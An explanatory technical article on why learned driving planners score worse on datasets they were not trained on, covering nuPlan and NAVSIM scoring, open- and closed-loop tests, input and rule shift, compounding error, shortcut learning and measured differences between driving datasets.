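# Why learned driving planners lose performance on datasets they were not trained on

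## How learned planners are trained and scored

A motion planner is the part of a self-driving car's software that computes the path and speed the car should follow over the next few seconds. Perception software first locates the lanes and surrounding traffic, and a controller then turns the plan into steering, throttle and brake commands. Traditionally, engineers write planners as explicit rules. A learned planner is trained on data, mostly recordings of people driving. Its appeal is that it can improve with more data, without engineers having to write more rules.

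Learned planners now drive well in simulations built from the dataset they were trained on, but their scores often drop sharply on recordings from another city, vehicle or sensor set. The meaning of this drop depends on how the planner was trained and how the test computes its score.

### Inputs and outputs

Much of the research uses nuPlan, a dataset of recorded driving with its own simulator. *Rethinking Imitation-based Planner for Autonomous Driving* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) says that a planner in nuPlan receives the tracks of surrounding road users over the past two seconds, the motion of the car it controls (the "ego vehicle"), the traffic lights, a detailed map, speed limits and a route. The planner outputs a trajectory for the next eight seconds as a series of timed positions and headings. The controller carries out only the beginning of this trajectory, because the planner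 receives new input and produces a new one a tenth of a second later.

An object-level planner works from a map and a list of tracked road users rather than from images. Benchmarks give it unusually clean input. nuPlan's tracks, for example, come from an offline labelling system that can use later frames to correct earlier ones. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024), the paper that describes nuPlan, reports a test in which noise was added to the tracks to mimic a car's live perception. The noise lowered the driving score of UrbanDriver, a learned planner, only from 0.67 to 0.64 out of 1.

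A camera-based planner works directly from camera images, with or without laser scans (lidar). The *NAVSIM* (2024) benchmark supplies eight camera views, a merged lidar scan, the car's speed and acceleration, and an instruction to go left, straight or right. An object-level planner can lose performance in a new place because the roads, maps or driving habits differ. A camera-based planner can also lose performance because the light, the look of the streets or the mounting of the cameras differs.

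### Rules, imitation and trial and error

A good set of hand-written rules is still hard to beat. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, built their planner PDM-Closed on the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula more than twenty years old. IDM keeps the car on the centreline of its lane and sets only the acceleration:

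acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (g/s)²]

Here a is the maximum acceleration, v the current speed, v₀ the target speed, s the gap to the vehicle ahead and g the target gap, which grows with speed. The exponent δ controls how sharply acceleration falls as v approaches v₀. On an empty road and well below v₀, the car accelerates at close to a. When s shrinks to g, the bracket is zero or negative, so the car stops accelerating or brakes.

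PDM-Closed generates fifteen candidate trajectories by running this formula at five target speeds, from 20% to 100% of the speed limit, on each of three paths (the centreline and one metre to either side). It assumes that all other road users keep their present speed and heading, simulates each candidate for four seconds, scores it for collisions, road departures, progress and comfort, and outputs the best. If the best candidate would end in a collision within two seconds, the car makes an emergency stop. The internal scoring closely follows nuPlan's own driving score, so a high nuPlan result for PDM-Closed partly reflects that the planner was designed to fit the test.

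Imitation learning replaces the rules with examples of human driving. The training program picks a moment from a recording, has the planner output a trajectory, and adjusts the network to bring that trajectory closer to the one the human drove. PlanTF, by Cheng and colleagues, trains a transformer this way on up to a million frames of nuPlan. A transformer is a neural network that relates every element of its input to every other. Because the recordings contain few examples of a car recovering from its own mistakes, PlanTF's training shifts the ego vehicle off its recorded position and keeps the human path as the target. It also hides the car's speed, acceleration and steering angle at random, which stops the network from simply extrapolating the current motion. Among later imitation planners, PLUTO also trains on altered scenes, for instance with the leading vehicle deleted or a traffic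 light inverted, and Diffusion Planner refines its path through repeated denoising steps, as *CarPLAN* (2026) summarises.

Reinforcement learning trains a planner in simulation, without needing a human path to copy. Training reinforces behaviour that increases the planner's reward. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward that is essentially the share of the route completed, with deductions for infractions.

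### The datasets

Most of the evidence on transfer comes from a few public datasets built for different purposes. nuPlan was built for planning. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset, presented in *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), is used chiefly to train models that predict where other road users will go, as is the forecasting part of *Argoverse 2* (Wilson, Qi and colleagues, 2023). *One Thousand and One Hours* (Houston, Chen and colleagues, 2020) presented the Lyft Level 5 data for both prediction and planning. These four datasets all contain the tracks and maps that object-level planners use. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) presented a much smaller set of labelled sensor data for perception research, and builders of camera-based planners adopted it.

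| Dataset | Hours | Where | Form of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | 1,282 | Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh, Singapore | Tracks and maps; sensor data for 128 hours; simulator |
| Waymo Open Motion | 574 | Six US cities, 1,750 km of road | Tracks and maps, 20-second segments |
| Lyft Level 5 | 1,118 | One 6.8-mile route in Palo Alto | Tracks and map, 25-second scenes |
| Argoverse 2 (forecasting) | 763 | Austin, Detroit, Miami, Palo Alto, Pittsburgh, Washington, D.C. | Tracks and maps, 11-second scenarios |
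| nuScenes | 5.5 | Boston, Singapore | 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds: cameras, radar, lidar |
| NAVSIM | Selected from 120 | nuPlan's recordings | Cameras and lidar; about 103,000 training and 12,000 test samples |

Several of these six datasets share recordings or cities. NAVSIM draws on OpenScene, a slimmed-down redistribution of nuPlan, so a planner that moves from nuPlan to NAVSIM stays within the same body of recordings. nuScenes was recorded in Boston and Singapore (*CoverNet*, 2019), and nuPlan covers both cities. Argoverse 2 shares Pittsburgh with nuPlan and Palo Alto with Lyft. Hours of driving also don't reliably indicate variety. Lyft's 1,118 hours cover about 10 km of road, while Argoverse 2's 763 hours cover 2,220 km.

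### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An open-loop test compares the planned path with the recorded human path without carrying out the plan. nuPlan's version measures errors in position and heading over horizons of three, five and eight seconds. An average position error of 8 metres or more scores zero on that measure. The whole scene scores zero if the plan strays beyond a set distance from the human path (6 metres at the three-second horizon, 16 metres at the eight-second horizon) in more than 30% of the comparisons.

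In a closed-loop test, the simulator moves the ego vehicle according to the plan, and the planner's next input starts from the new position, so a small error at one step carries over to the next. A closed-loop nuPlan simulation lasts 15 seconds. The other vehicles either replay their recorded motion (non-reactive traffic) or follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and respond to the ego vehicle (reactive traffic).

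Neither kind of traffic is realistic. Replayed vehicles don't react when the ego vehicle departs from the recording, which makes them far too aggressive. Dauner and colleagues consider the IDM vehicles, which stick to their centrelines, too passive. The kind of traffic affects even a human driver's score. When Jaeger and colleagues had the simulator follow the human's recorded path, the score fell from 93.5 out of 100 in non-reactive traffic to 80.3 in reactive traffic, mostly because the collision sub-score fell from 98.8 to 85.6.

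### How the nuPlan and NAVSIM scores work

nuPlan's closed-loop score multiplies a set of hard conditions by a weighted average of softer ones. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, in *Supplementary Material for Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, set out the parts. Four act as multipliers:

- **Collisions:** 0 for an at-fault collision with a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, 0.5 for one with a static object such as a traffic cone, otherwise 1.
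- **Drivable area:** 0 if the car leaves it, otherwise 1.
- **Driving direction:** 0 after more than 6 metres in oncoming traffic, 0.5 after more than 2 metres, otherwise 1.
- **Making progress:** 0 if the car covers less than 20% of the distance the human covered, otherwise 1.

The weighted average has four parts as well. Time to collision (weight 5) is 1 if the car always stays more than 0.95 seconds from a collision, assuming that everyone holds speed and heading, and 0 if it does not. Progress (weight 5) is the share of the human's distance, capped at 1. Speed-limit compliance has weight 4 and comfort weight 2. Hence:

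scene score = (product of the four multipliers) × (5 × time to collision + 5 × progress + 4 × speed limit + 2 × comfort) / 16

Suppose a car breaks no rule, rides comfortably and covers 80% of the human driver's distance. The average is (5 + 4 + 4 + 2) / 16 = 0.94, every multiplier is 1, and the scene scores 94 out of 100. If the car also follows another vehicle too closely at one moment, the time-to-collision term becomes 0 and the score falls to 10/16, or 63. If the car instead clips a cone, the score is 47. If it instead hits a cyclist, the score is 0, however well it drives for the rest of the scene.

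The published score is the mean over all scenes, so very different driving can produce the same score. A score of 60 can come from cautious, mediocre driving in every scene, or from near-perfect driving in two-thirds of scenes and collisions in the rest. When a planner's score drops on a new dataset, readers need the sub-scores to tell these cases apart.

The three example planners can be compared on Val14, a widely used selection of 1,118 nuPlan scenes. In Jaeger and colleagues' own tests, PDM-Closed scored 92.8 in non-reactive traffic and 92.1 in reactive traffic, CaRL scored 91.3 and 90.6, and PlanTF scored 84.6 and 76.1. PlanTF, the imitation planner, lost over eight points because the simulated traffic behaved differently from the recorded traffic, even though the cities, maps and scenes were unchanged.

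NAVSIM applies the same idea to camera-based planners, for which a full closed loop would require realistic new images at every step. The planner outputs one four-second trajectory from real sensor data. The simulator carries it out without asking for another plan, and the other road users follow their recordings. The formula in *NAVSIM* keeps two multipliers, collisions and drivable area:

NAVSIM score = collisions × drivable area × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

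With 80% progress and no faults, this gives 11/12, or 92 out of 100. Progress is measured against a safe maximum that PDM-Closed finds for the scene, which is why even the human recordings score only 94.8 on the standard test set. TransFuser, a comparatively small camera-and-lidar planner, scored 84.0. A network that received only the car's own motion and the navigation instruction still scored 65.6, so a score in the sixties is weak evidence that a planner uses its cameras. The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score that, according to *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026), also covers driving direction, traffic lights, lane keeping and a second measure of comfort. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

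### Why the two kinds of test disagree

In 2023, researchers usually trained planners to forecast the human driver's path and often judged them by the accuracy of that forecast. Dauner and colleagues found that on nuPlan, planners with more accurate forecasts tended to drive worse. Plain IDM scored 38 in the open-loop test and 76 in the closed-loop test with non-reactive traffic. PDM-Open, a small network that received only the lane centreline and the car's own motion, and so had no information about other road users, had the best open-loop score, 86, but scored 50 in the closed loop. PDM-Closed scored 42 in the open loop and 93 in the closed loop.

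One scene shows how open-loop and closed-loop scores can differ. IDM took a different lane from the human driver but stayed safely on the road, which lowered its open-loop score but not its closed-loop score. PDM-Open predicted the human's lane correctly, but in simulation its small errors compounded and it left the road. The scores also differ because nuPlan's controller uses only the first two seconds of a plan, whereas the open-loop score covers all eight.

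Cheng and colleagues, who developed PlanTF, found the same conflict within a single design. With the car's past motion as input, their baseline network scored 90 in the open loop and 57 in the closed loop with non-reactive traffic. With only the current position and heading, its open-loop score fell to 81 and its closed-loop score rose to 86. They attribute the difference to shortcut learning, saying that the car's recent motion predicts its next motion so well that the network can fit the recordings without using the causes of the driver's behaviour. Without the shifted starting positions, the position-and-heading version scored only 72 in the closed loop.

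The 2023 comparison of planner types is out of date. The best learned planner it tested, PlanCNN, trailed plain IDM, but CaRL has since come within two points of PDM-Closed. The warning about open-loop scores has held up better. *NAVSIM* compared 151 planner variants and reports that, for every planner type, its simulation-based score tracked closed-loop results more closely than nuPlan's open-loop score did. A good NAVSIM score still does not guarantee good closed-loop driving, because errors have little time to accumulate in four seconds without feedback. A transfer study that reports only distances from the human path is weaker evidence about driving than one that tests the planner in closed loop.

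### Zero-shot transfer and the ordinary test set

Zero-shot transfer means testing a planner on a dataset it was not trained on at all. The training dataset is called the source, and the test dataset is called the target. A standard benchmark also tests a planner on data it has not seen, but that data comes from the same dataset as the training data, which the dataset's makers have split into training and test sets.

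nuPlan's training and test sets may cover the same parts of the same city. Karnchanachari and colleagues keep recordings from one city and one day together in a single set, and they balance the sets so that each has a similar mix of cities and driving situations. The same fleet of 31 identically equipped cars recorded all of it. Houston and colleagues divide the Lyft data by vehicle, and since every vehicle drove the one route, the test set consists of the training road on other drives. Wilson and colleagues split Argoverse 2 at random across its six cities. A held-out score from any of these measures how well a planner handles new traffic on familiar roads. The developers of the example planners acknowledge the limit: Jaeger and colleagues point out that Val14 permits training in the towns used for evaluation and that they did not investigate new ones, and Dauner and colleagues list unseen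 towns among the conditions they left untested.

Karnchanachari and colleagues tested a planner in nuPlan cities it was not trained on, which the standard split does not do. They trained UrbanDriver on Las Vegas alone and tested it in all four of the dataset's cities. In non-reactive traffic it scored 0.57 in Las Vegas, 0.49 in Boston, 0.39 in Pittsburgh and 0.23 in Singapore, where traffic keeps left. The cars, sensors and labelling system were the same throughout, so they cannot explain the drop. Part of it may be due to harder scenes in the other cities, which the experiment cannot rule out because it includes no planners trained in those cities for comparison.

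## Theory: why errors grow on unfamiliar data

Theory offers several explanations for drops like UrbanDriver's between Las Vegas and Singapore, and they call for different remedies.

### Input shift and rule shift

Under input shift, which statisticians call covariate shift, the target dataset contains different situations from the training data, but the right action in each situation stays the same. For example, a planner trained on wide boulevards may have had no examples of narrow streets with cars parked on both sides, so it hasn't learned how to drive down them, even though the right way to do so is the same in every city. Under rule shift, or conditional shift, the same situation calls for a different action in the target dataset.

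Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, give examples from within the United States. A planner that learned to turn at intersections in San Francisco may work well in Washington, D.C., but in New York City it would turn right on red, which the city bans. In Pittsburgh, drivers turning left often go ahead of oncoming traffic when the light changes, so a planner that accelerates on green would have to brake often and uncomfortably.

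The starkest case is a switch from left-hand to right-hand traffic. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained an imitation planner on nuPlan's Singapore recordings and tested it in Boston. The planner drove every moving vehicle. In one scene, a car kept left, drifted into the oncoming lane and hit another car head-on after 3.6 seconds. Of all runs, 63.3% failed to reach their goal, 11.2% involved a collision, and 33.3% ran out of time without the car crashing or leaving the road. Driving on the wrong side may also cause a car to leave the road or miss its goal, so these counts don't separate the effect of the changed traffic rule from that of unfamiliar road shapes.

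The same difference between cities can be input shift or rule shift, depending on what the planner's input includes. If the map marks the direction of travel in every lane, a Boston street and a Singapore street are different inputs, but following the marked direction is right in both, so the difference is input shift. If the map shows only the edges of the road, the planner can receive identical inputs in the two cities and have to keep right in Boston but left in Singapore, which is rule shift.

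### A planner trained on both sides of the road

Suppose a planner receives a straight, empty two-way road without markings and has to choose a position x, in metres to the right of the road's centre. Human drivers in right-hand traffic keep to +1.75 and those in left-hand traffic to −1.75. Half of the training scenes come from each, and nothing in the input tells them apart. If training minimises the average squared distance from the human position, then:

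average error = ½ (x − 1.75)² + ½ (x + 1.75)² = x² + 3.06

The minimum is at x = 0, so the trained planner drives down the middle of the road, which is wrong everywhere. The correct right-hand position has an average squared error of 6.13, twice as high, because it has no error in half the scenes and is 3.5 metres off in the rest. Training on ten times as much data in the same proportions would not change the formula or the answer.

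Other training methods don't solve the problem. When right-hand and left-hand traffic are evenly mixed, using absolute instead of squared distance gives every position between the two lanes the same average error, 1.75 metres, so training doesn't favour a correct lane over the middle. If 90% of the scenes come from right-hand traffic, squared distance puts the car at 1.4 metres, while absolute distance puts it at 1.75, the same position as if there were no left-hand scenes. A planner that outputs several candidate paths could keep both lanes as options, but with an even mix it would still pick the wrong one half the time. Adding an input s that is +1 in right-hand traffic and −1 in left-hand traffic solves the problem, because the position 1.75 × s is exactly right in every scene.

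Real scenes usually contain clues to local driving rules, such as oncoming cars or road signs, but Zhu and colleagues call training across cities without location information "ill-posed". They measured how much a city label helps by training camera-based planners on 11 cities from Argoverse 2, nuScenes and Waymo data. Attaching the label to the network's other features reduced the average distance from the human path by less than 2%. A dedicated module with extra training objectives reduced it by about 9%. Singapore, the only one of the 11 cities with left-hand traffic, improved by about 6%, less than the average. The images and the car's position on the road probably already show which side to drive on, and the car cannot drift out of its lane in an open-loop test.

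In closed-loop tests in the CARLA driving simulator, some with left-hand driving, Zhu and colleagues report a driving score of 0.50 for their planner and 0.36 for an older one. The two planners also differ in architecture, so the gap can't be attributed to the label alone.

More data can therefore correct input shift if it covers the missing situations. To correct rule shift, the planner also needs an input that identifies the place or the rule in force there.

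### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a general limit on how badly a model can do after a change of dataset. It applies to classifiers that answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake. Leaving aside a term for the limited size of the samples, it reads:

target error ≤ source error + ½ × distance + λ

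The source error is the share of wrong answers on the source dataset. The distance compares the two datasets' inputs and does not use the correct answers. Any two classifiers that the training program could have produced have one disagreement rate on source inputs and another on target inputs. The distance is twice the largest difference between these two rates over all such pairs. The last term, λ, is the best joint error, which is the lowest sum of source and target errors that any one of these classifiers can achieve.

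The proof compares the trained classifier with this best joint classifier. On the source data, the rate at which the two disagree is at most the sum of their error rates. On the target data, that rate can be higher than on the source data by at most half the distance. Adding the joint classifier's target error gives the bound. If the source error is 2%, half the distance is 10% and λ is 3%, the target error is at most 15%.

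The empty road shows why λ matters. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether to drive on the right half of the road. The answer is always yes in Boston and always no in Singapore, but the inputs are identical, so the distance between the datasets is zero. A classifier trained in Boston has a source error of zero and is wrong every time in Singapore. Any classifier's error rates in the two cities add up to 100%, so λ is 1 and the bound permits total failure. A small distance between datasets is therefore reassuring only if one planner could do well on both.

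A simpler version of the bound replaces λ with a direct measure of how much the correct answers differ. In *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) calls the two differences "covariate shift" and "posterior drift", which correspond to input shift and rule shift. Ben-David and colleagues expect the correct answers to differ little in practice. That is reasonable for one of their examples, a spam filter moved from one group of email users to another, but not for a planner moved to left-hand traffic.

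Researchers can rarely calculate the bound for a planner. Calculating λ requires the correct actions in the target dataset, which are unavailable in a real zero-shot transfer, and a search for the best joint planner. Calculating the distance exactly is intractable for most families of models. Ben-David and colleagues approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and the better the classifier separates them, the greater the estimated distance. A large network could probably tell Boston's maps from Singapore's almost every time, even by details irrelevant to driving, and the bound would then allow an error of up to 100%.

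The sampling term can also make the bound too large to be useful. It equals 4 × √[(2V ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m], where V measures how flexible the family of models is, m is the number of samples from each dataset and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. If V and m are both one million, the term exceeds 21, although an error rate can't exceed 1. Planners also output paths rather than yes-or-no answers, and measuring error differently changes the form of the bound.

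The formula is still useful as a list of what can go wrong. However, it takes the inputs in each dataset as given, so it omits the important fact that the planner's actions determine its next inputs in closed-loop driving.

### Compounding error

An imitation planner learns from situations that human drivers reached. One mistake can put the car somewhere no human driver went, where the planner is more likely to make another. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting bound grows with the square of the number of steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows:

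planner's total cost ≤ human's total cost + T² × ε

Here T is the number of steps, and ε is the chance that the planner chooses a different action from the human in situations the human reached. Each step adds a penalty between 0 and 1. T is squared because a mistake can happen at any of the T steps and can raise the penalty at up to T steps.

For a 15-second nuPlan simulation at 10 steps a second, T is 150. Suppose a bad step counts as 1 and a good one as 0, and the human makes no mistakes. The table gives the expected number of bad steps for two error rates.

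| Error rate per step | If every mistake stays isolated | If the car never recovers from its first mistake | Ross and Bagnell's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.15 | 10.8 | 22.5 |
| 1% | 1.5 | 72.9 | 225, capped at 150 |

At an error rate of 1%, the bound exceeds the number of steps in the drive, so it gives no information. The bound describes the worst case, and planners that recover from small mistakes do far better. Still, the calculation shows how a modest drop in accuracy in a new city could make driving much worse. If the error rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the share of drives with at least one mistake would rise from 14% to 78%.

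Ross and colleagues also show when the growth is only linear. Suppose the human driver could take over after any single mistake and recover with at most u extra bad steps. A planner with error rate ε in the situations *it* reaches then averages at most u × T × ε extra bad steps per drive. With u = 5 and ε = 0.1%, that limit is 0.75. Their method, DAgger, aims for linear growth by letting the planner drive, asking an expert for the right action in each situation that comes up, adding the answers to the training data and retraining. A fixed set of recordings doesn't allow this, because the human driver is no longer there to ask. PlanTF's shifted starting positions are a simple substitute.

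The worst case is more severe for driving because steering and acceleration are continuous. A planner never matches the human path exactly, so counting mistakes requires some tolerance for small deviations. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that simple imitators can suffer errors that grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in seemingly benign systems. For example, if each step enlarged a sideways error by 2%, 5 centimetres would become almost a metre after 150 steps. The paper also shows that sufficiently varied expert data prevents this growth, which is a reason to include corrections and recoveries in the recordings.

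### Shortcut learning from the car's own motion

Some planners fail in closed loop because they have learned to rely on a cue that accompanies an action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network can fit the recordings by braking when the light is on. On the road, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because nobody has braked yet and the light is off. An identical network trained with the dashboard hidden has to respond to the pedestrian instead. Held-out recordings don't reveal the fault, since the light comes on with the brakes there too.

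The car's own past motion is a similar cue. A planner that chooses one action at a time might simply repeat the last one. If the human driver waits 30 seconds at a red light, the planner makes 300 decisions and gets only one wrong, when the driver sets off, but in closed loop it never sets off. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists this "inertia problem" among the best-known cases of causal confusion, and *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls the general habit of repeating the previous action the "copycat problem".

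Copying past motion helps in an open-loop test because that motion is always a human's. If the human has begun to slow for a pedestrian, a planner that copies the slowing will forecast well even if it ignores the pedestrian. In closed loop, the past motion is the planner's own, so copying it prolongs the planner's errors.

In two experiments, planners given the car's past motion predicted human driving better but drove worse. De Haan and colleagues reproduce results from an earlier study in the video game GTA V, in which a network with access to the car's past path predicted held-out human actions better than one without. When it drove, it covered little more than half the distance the other network did and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4), though collision counts varied widely. On nuPlan, Dauner and colleagues gave past motion to a version of PDM-Open that lacked the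 lane centreline. Its open-loop score rose from 69 to 72, but its closed-loop score in non-reactive traffic fell from 50 to 34. With the centreline, adding past motion raised the open-loop score by only one point and lowered the closed-loop score by three.

Training on recoveries doesn't remove the shortcut. When Cheng and colleagues trained planners with shifted starting positions, the position-and-heading planner improved, but the closed-loop score of the version with past motion stayed at about 65, even when they also generated a corrected path back. They also found the shortcut in a planner that received only the present speed, acceleration and steering angle. In one left turn, changing the steering-angle input from 0.15 to 0.5 radians sent the planned path off the road.

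A planner needs its current speed to plan a smooth continuation, so PlanTF hides these inputs at random during training instead of removing them all. It encodes each of the three inputs separately and discards each with a probability of 75%, but always keeps position and heading. The planner therefore often has to work out the human's path from the road and traffic during training, but it can use all the inputs when it drives. In Cheng and colleagues' tests on randomly selected nuPlan scenes, this raised the closed-loop score from 83.2 to 86.5 in non-reactive traffic and from 74.8 to 80.6 in reactive traffic, while the open-loop score fell from 88.6 to 87.1. These tests stayed within nuPlan's cities, so they don't show that hiding inputs helps in a new city. *UniPlanner* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the history but freezes the part of the network that processes it.

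Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) argues that what others call causal confusion is a more visible case of covariate shift, which arises because the planner's actions change its own inputs. If so, the natural remedy is to ask an expert what to do in the situations the planner reaches. If instead the misleading input is itself the problem, removing or hiding it makes more sense.

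The evidence on whether more data helps is mixed. In de Haan and colleagues' control tasks, imitators that received the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to match those that did not, or never matched them. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* analyses a case where copying the input reproduces part of the training target exactly, so no amount of data removes the shortcut. It also finds no evidence that a fix for one kind of shortcut works for another.

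### What the theory predicts

These arguments lead to predictions that transfer experiments can test:

- A move between right-hand and left-hand traffic should cost more than a move between cities with the same rules. Recordings from more right-hand cities should help a planner in a new right-hand city but do much less for it in Singapore.
- Pooling datasets from places with the same rules should help if they add missing situations. Pooling places with conflicting rules should hurt unless the input reveals which rules apply.
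- Fine-tuning should cause little forgetting where only the situations differ, provided that the network can represent both datasets. Where the rules conflict and the input doesn't identify the place, no single planner can do well on both datasets, so gains on the target must come at the source's expense.
- Closed-loop scores should fall more than open-loop accuracy suggests, and longer simulations should show larger losses.
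- A planner that copies its own past motion may appear to transfer well in an open-loop test, because cars in every city tend to keep moving as they were. It should do worse in closed loop, and random errors in how the car carries out its plans should expose the weakness even in the source cities.
- Reinforcement learning should reduce compounding error and copying, because the planner trains on the consequences of its own actions. *CarPlanner* (2025) claims this advantage on nuPlan. It should not protect a planner from road layouts, traffic behaviour or rules that its training simulator lacked.

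## Measured differences between driving datasets

Two real driving datasets usually differ in both their situations and their rules, which theory treats separately, and also in how their makers recorded and labelled the traffic. Researchers have measured many of the differences in roads, traffic and labels, but very little about how people's driving differs between cities.

### Roads and traffic

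Keswani and Bhattacharyya (2025), in *Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations*, sampled 5,000 training scenes from Waymo and 5,000 from nuPlan's Boston recordings. Their averages differ widely:

| Average per scene | Waymo | nuPlan, Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | 85.18 | 52.18 |
| Pedestrians | 11.90 | 22.06 |
| Distance driven by the ego vehicle | 130 m | 90 m |
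| Intersection ratio | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Waymo's scenes have 63% more vehicles than Boston's, while Boston's have nearly twice as many pedestrians. *ScenarioNet* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) reports nearly the same averages for much larger collections. Its scenes last 20 seconds, so distances of 130 and 90 metres correspond to average speeds of about 23 and 16 km/h. It excludes every scene in which the ego vehicle moved less than 10 metres, which probably removed many waits at red lights.

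The vehicle counts are hard to interpret as a measure of moving traffic because they probably include parked cars. *trajdata* (Ivanovic, Song et al., 2023) reports that 53.6% of the road users in Waymo never move. If the same share applied to Waymo's 85 vehicles, only about 40 would be moving, fewer than Boston's total of 52. For nuPlan, the stationary share is just 0.1%, which is implausible for city streets. Small jitters in the labelled positions may make parked cars appear to move.

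Li and colleagues also found traffic cones or barriers in every nuPlan scene from Boston and in no Waymo scene. This difference probably reflects the labels rather than the streets, because nuPlan has separate object classes for cones, barriers and construction signs, while the converted Waymo data has no such objects. In *UniTraj*, Feng, Bahari and colleagues (2024) found that manoeuvres differ too, with about twice as many turns in Waymo as in Argoverse 2 or nuScenes.

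nuPlan uses the same cars and labelling system in every city, so comparing its cities avoids most labelling differences. *LoRD* (Diehl, Karkus and colleagues, 2024) compares nuPlan's training data from Singapore with its data from Boston and Pittsburgh. In Singapore, the ego vehicle had fewer road users around it, they were more often far away, and speeds were lower. The paper plots these differences as curves without giving averages, so the comparison shows their direction but not their size.

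The scenes that differ most from nuPlan's are mostly from Germany. *Shift & Drift* (Canevaro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) converted drone recordings from the DeepScenario Open 3D dataset into nuPlan's format. Of the 1,182 scenes, 1,002 come from Munich, Stuttgart, Sindelfingen and Berlin, and 180 from San Francisco. They have many more pedestrians and cyclists than nuPlan's Val14 selection, and some take place in pedestrian areas and car parks. Sindelfingen supplies 490 of the scenes, so averages over the whole set depend heavily on it.

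### Sensors and labels

Datasets also differ in which road users they include and how accurately they record their positions. The table combines findings by Ivanovic and colleagues with the nuPlan paper's comparison of labelling methods.

| Dataset | Source of road-user labels | Stationary road users | Range of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | Offline software | 0.1% | Cut off at about 75–80 m |
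| Waymo | Offline software | 53.6% | Cut off at about 75–80 m |
| Lyft | Software on the car | 0.1% | Some beyond 200 m |
| nuScenes | People | 17.5% | Some beyond 200 m |

Lyft's tracks are much shorter than those in the other three datasets. Ivanovic and colleagues suggest this is partly because software on the car produced them, and it cannot use later frames as offline software can. Lyft also has no known type for 71.8% of its road users. However, it includes distant traffic that nuPlan leaves out, so a planner trained on Lyft receives some warning of that traffic. This matters because a car travelling at 72 km/h covers 80 metres in four seconds.

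No perfect record exists of where every road user was, so Ivanovic and colleagues counted implausible events: overlapping vehicles, vehicles off the road and accelerations above 0.4 g. Rates of overlap were mostly below 5%, and Waymo's automatic labels came close to nuScenes' human labels. All three kinds of event were orders of magnitude rarer in INTERACTION, a dataset filmed largely by drones. Both Waymo and Lyft contain road users with labelled speeds above 60 m/s (216 km/h), which are obvious errors.

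Karnchanachari and colleagues tested nuPlan's labelling software on 91 hand-labelled scenes. They used the F1 score, which combines missed and false detections and has a maximum of 100. The software scored 86.2 for short vehicles and 75.1 for pedestrians, compared with 72.0 and 59.5 for a detector light enough to run on a car.

Driving datasets differ in how they label traffic lights. Waymo and Lyft use the car's cameras to detect the state of each light, and Argoverse 2 has no traffic-light labels. nuPlan's software infers the state from traffic, labeling a light green if vehicles are crossing the junction and red if they are waiting or slowing down. In a check of about 1,000 frames, the inferred state was correct 68.7% of the time. The software also uses vehicles' later movements, so a green label partly reflects what the traffic did next. A planner may learn to rely on that information,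 which is missing from datasets whose labels come from images of the lights.

Recordings made from a car also omit anything hidden from that car. Suppose a parked van hid a pedestrian from the recording car. In a closed-loop test, the planner may take a different path and pass behind the van, where the simulator has only empty space. Canevaro and colleagues argue that such gaps make planners look safer than they are, although they do not measure how often this happens. Drone recordings largely avoid this problem, but they create a different mismatch, because a planner trained on nuPlan then receives the positions of people whom a car's sensors could not have detected.

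Drones also cover less ground. INTERACTION's maps contain 19 km of lanes, compared with 326 km in nuPlan's.

Recording length and map content also vary. Feng and colleagues list five seconds of past motion and six of future motion for Argoverse 2, one and eight for Waymo, and two and six for nuScenes. Map points are roughly half a metre apart in Waymo and one metre apart in nuScenes. At intersections, nuPlan and Lyft give the centre and edges of every possible path, whereas nuScenes gives only centrelines. Waymo has both, but many links between the centrelines and edges are missing, so Ivanovic and colleagues excluded it from their map analysis.

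For camera-based planners, datasets also differ in the number, position and calibration of the sensors. Each nuPlan car has eight cameras taking 10 images a second and five lidars scanning 20 times a second. A planner trained on data from these cars may receive fewer views, or views from other angles, on a different car.

### Local driving habits

Karnchanachari and colleagues name a local feature of each nuPlan city: double parking in Boston, crowded pick-up areas at casinos in Las Vegas, a left-turn custom in Pittsburgh and left-hand traffic in Singapore. They do not measure how drivers respond to these conditions, but they chart how often 73 types of scenario occur in each city. They designed the search for these scenarios to avoid false matches rather than to find every case, so a low count may mean that the search missed many examples.

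The drivers in these datasets may not be typical of their cities either. nuPlan's drivers worked for the company that collected the data, followed known routes, and were told to drive naturally and safely. Most other datasets mix manual and automated driving, according to Karnchanachari and colleagues, so a planner trained on them may partly imitate another planner. nuPlan also leaves out night driving and heavy rain, which would have made its labels less accurate.

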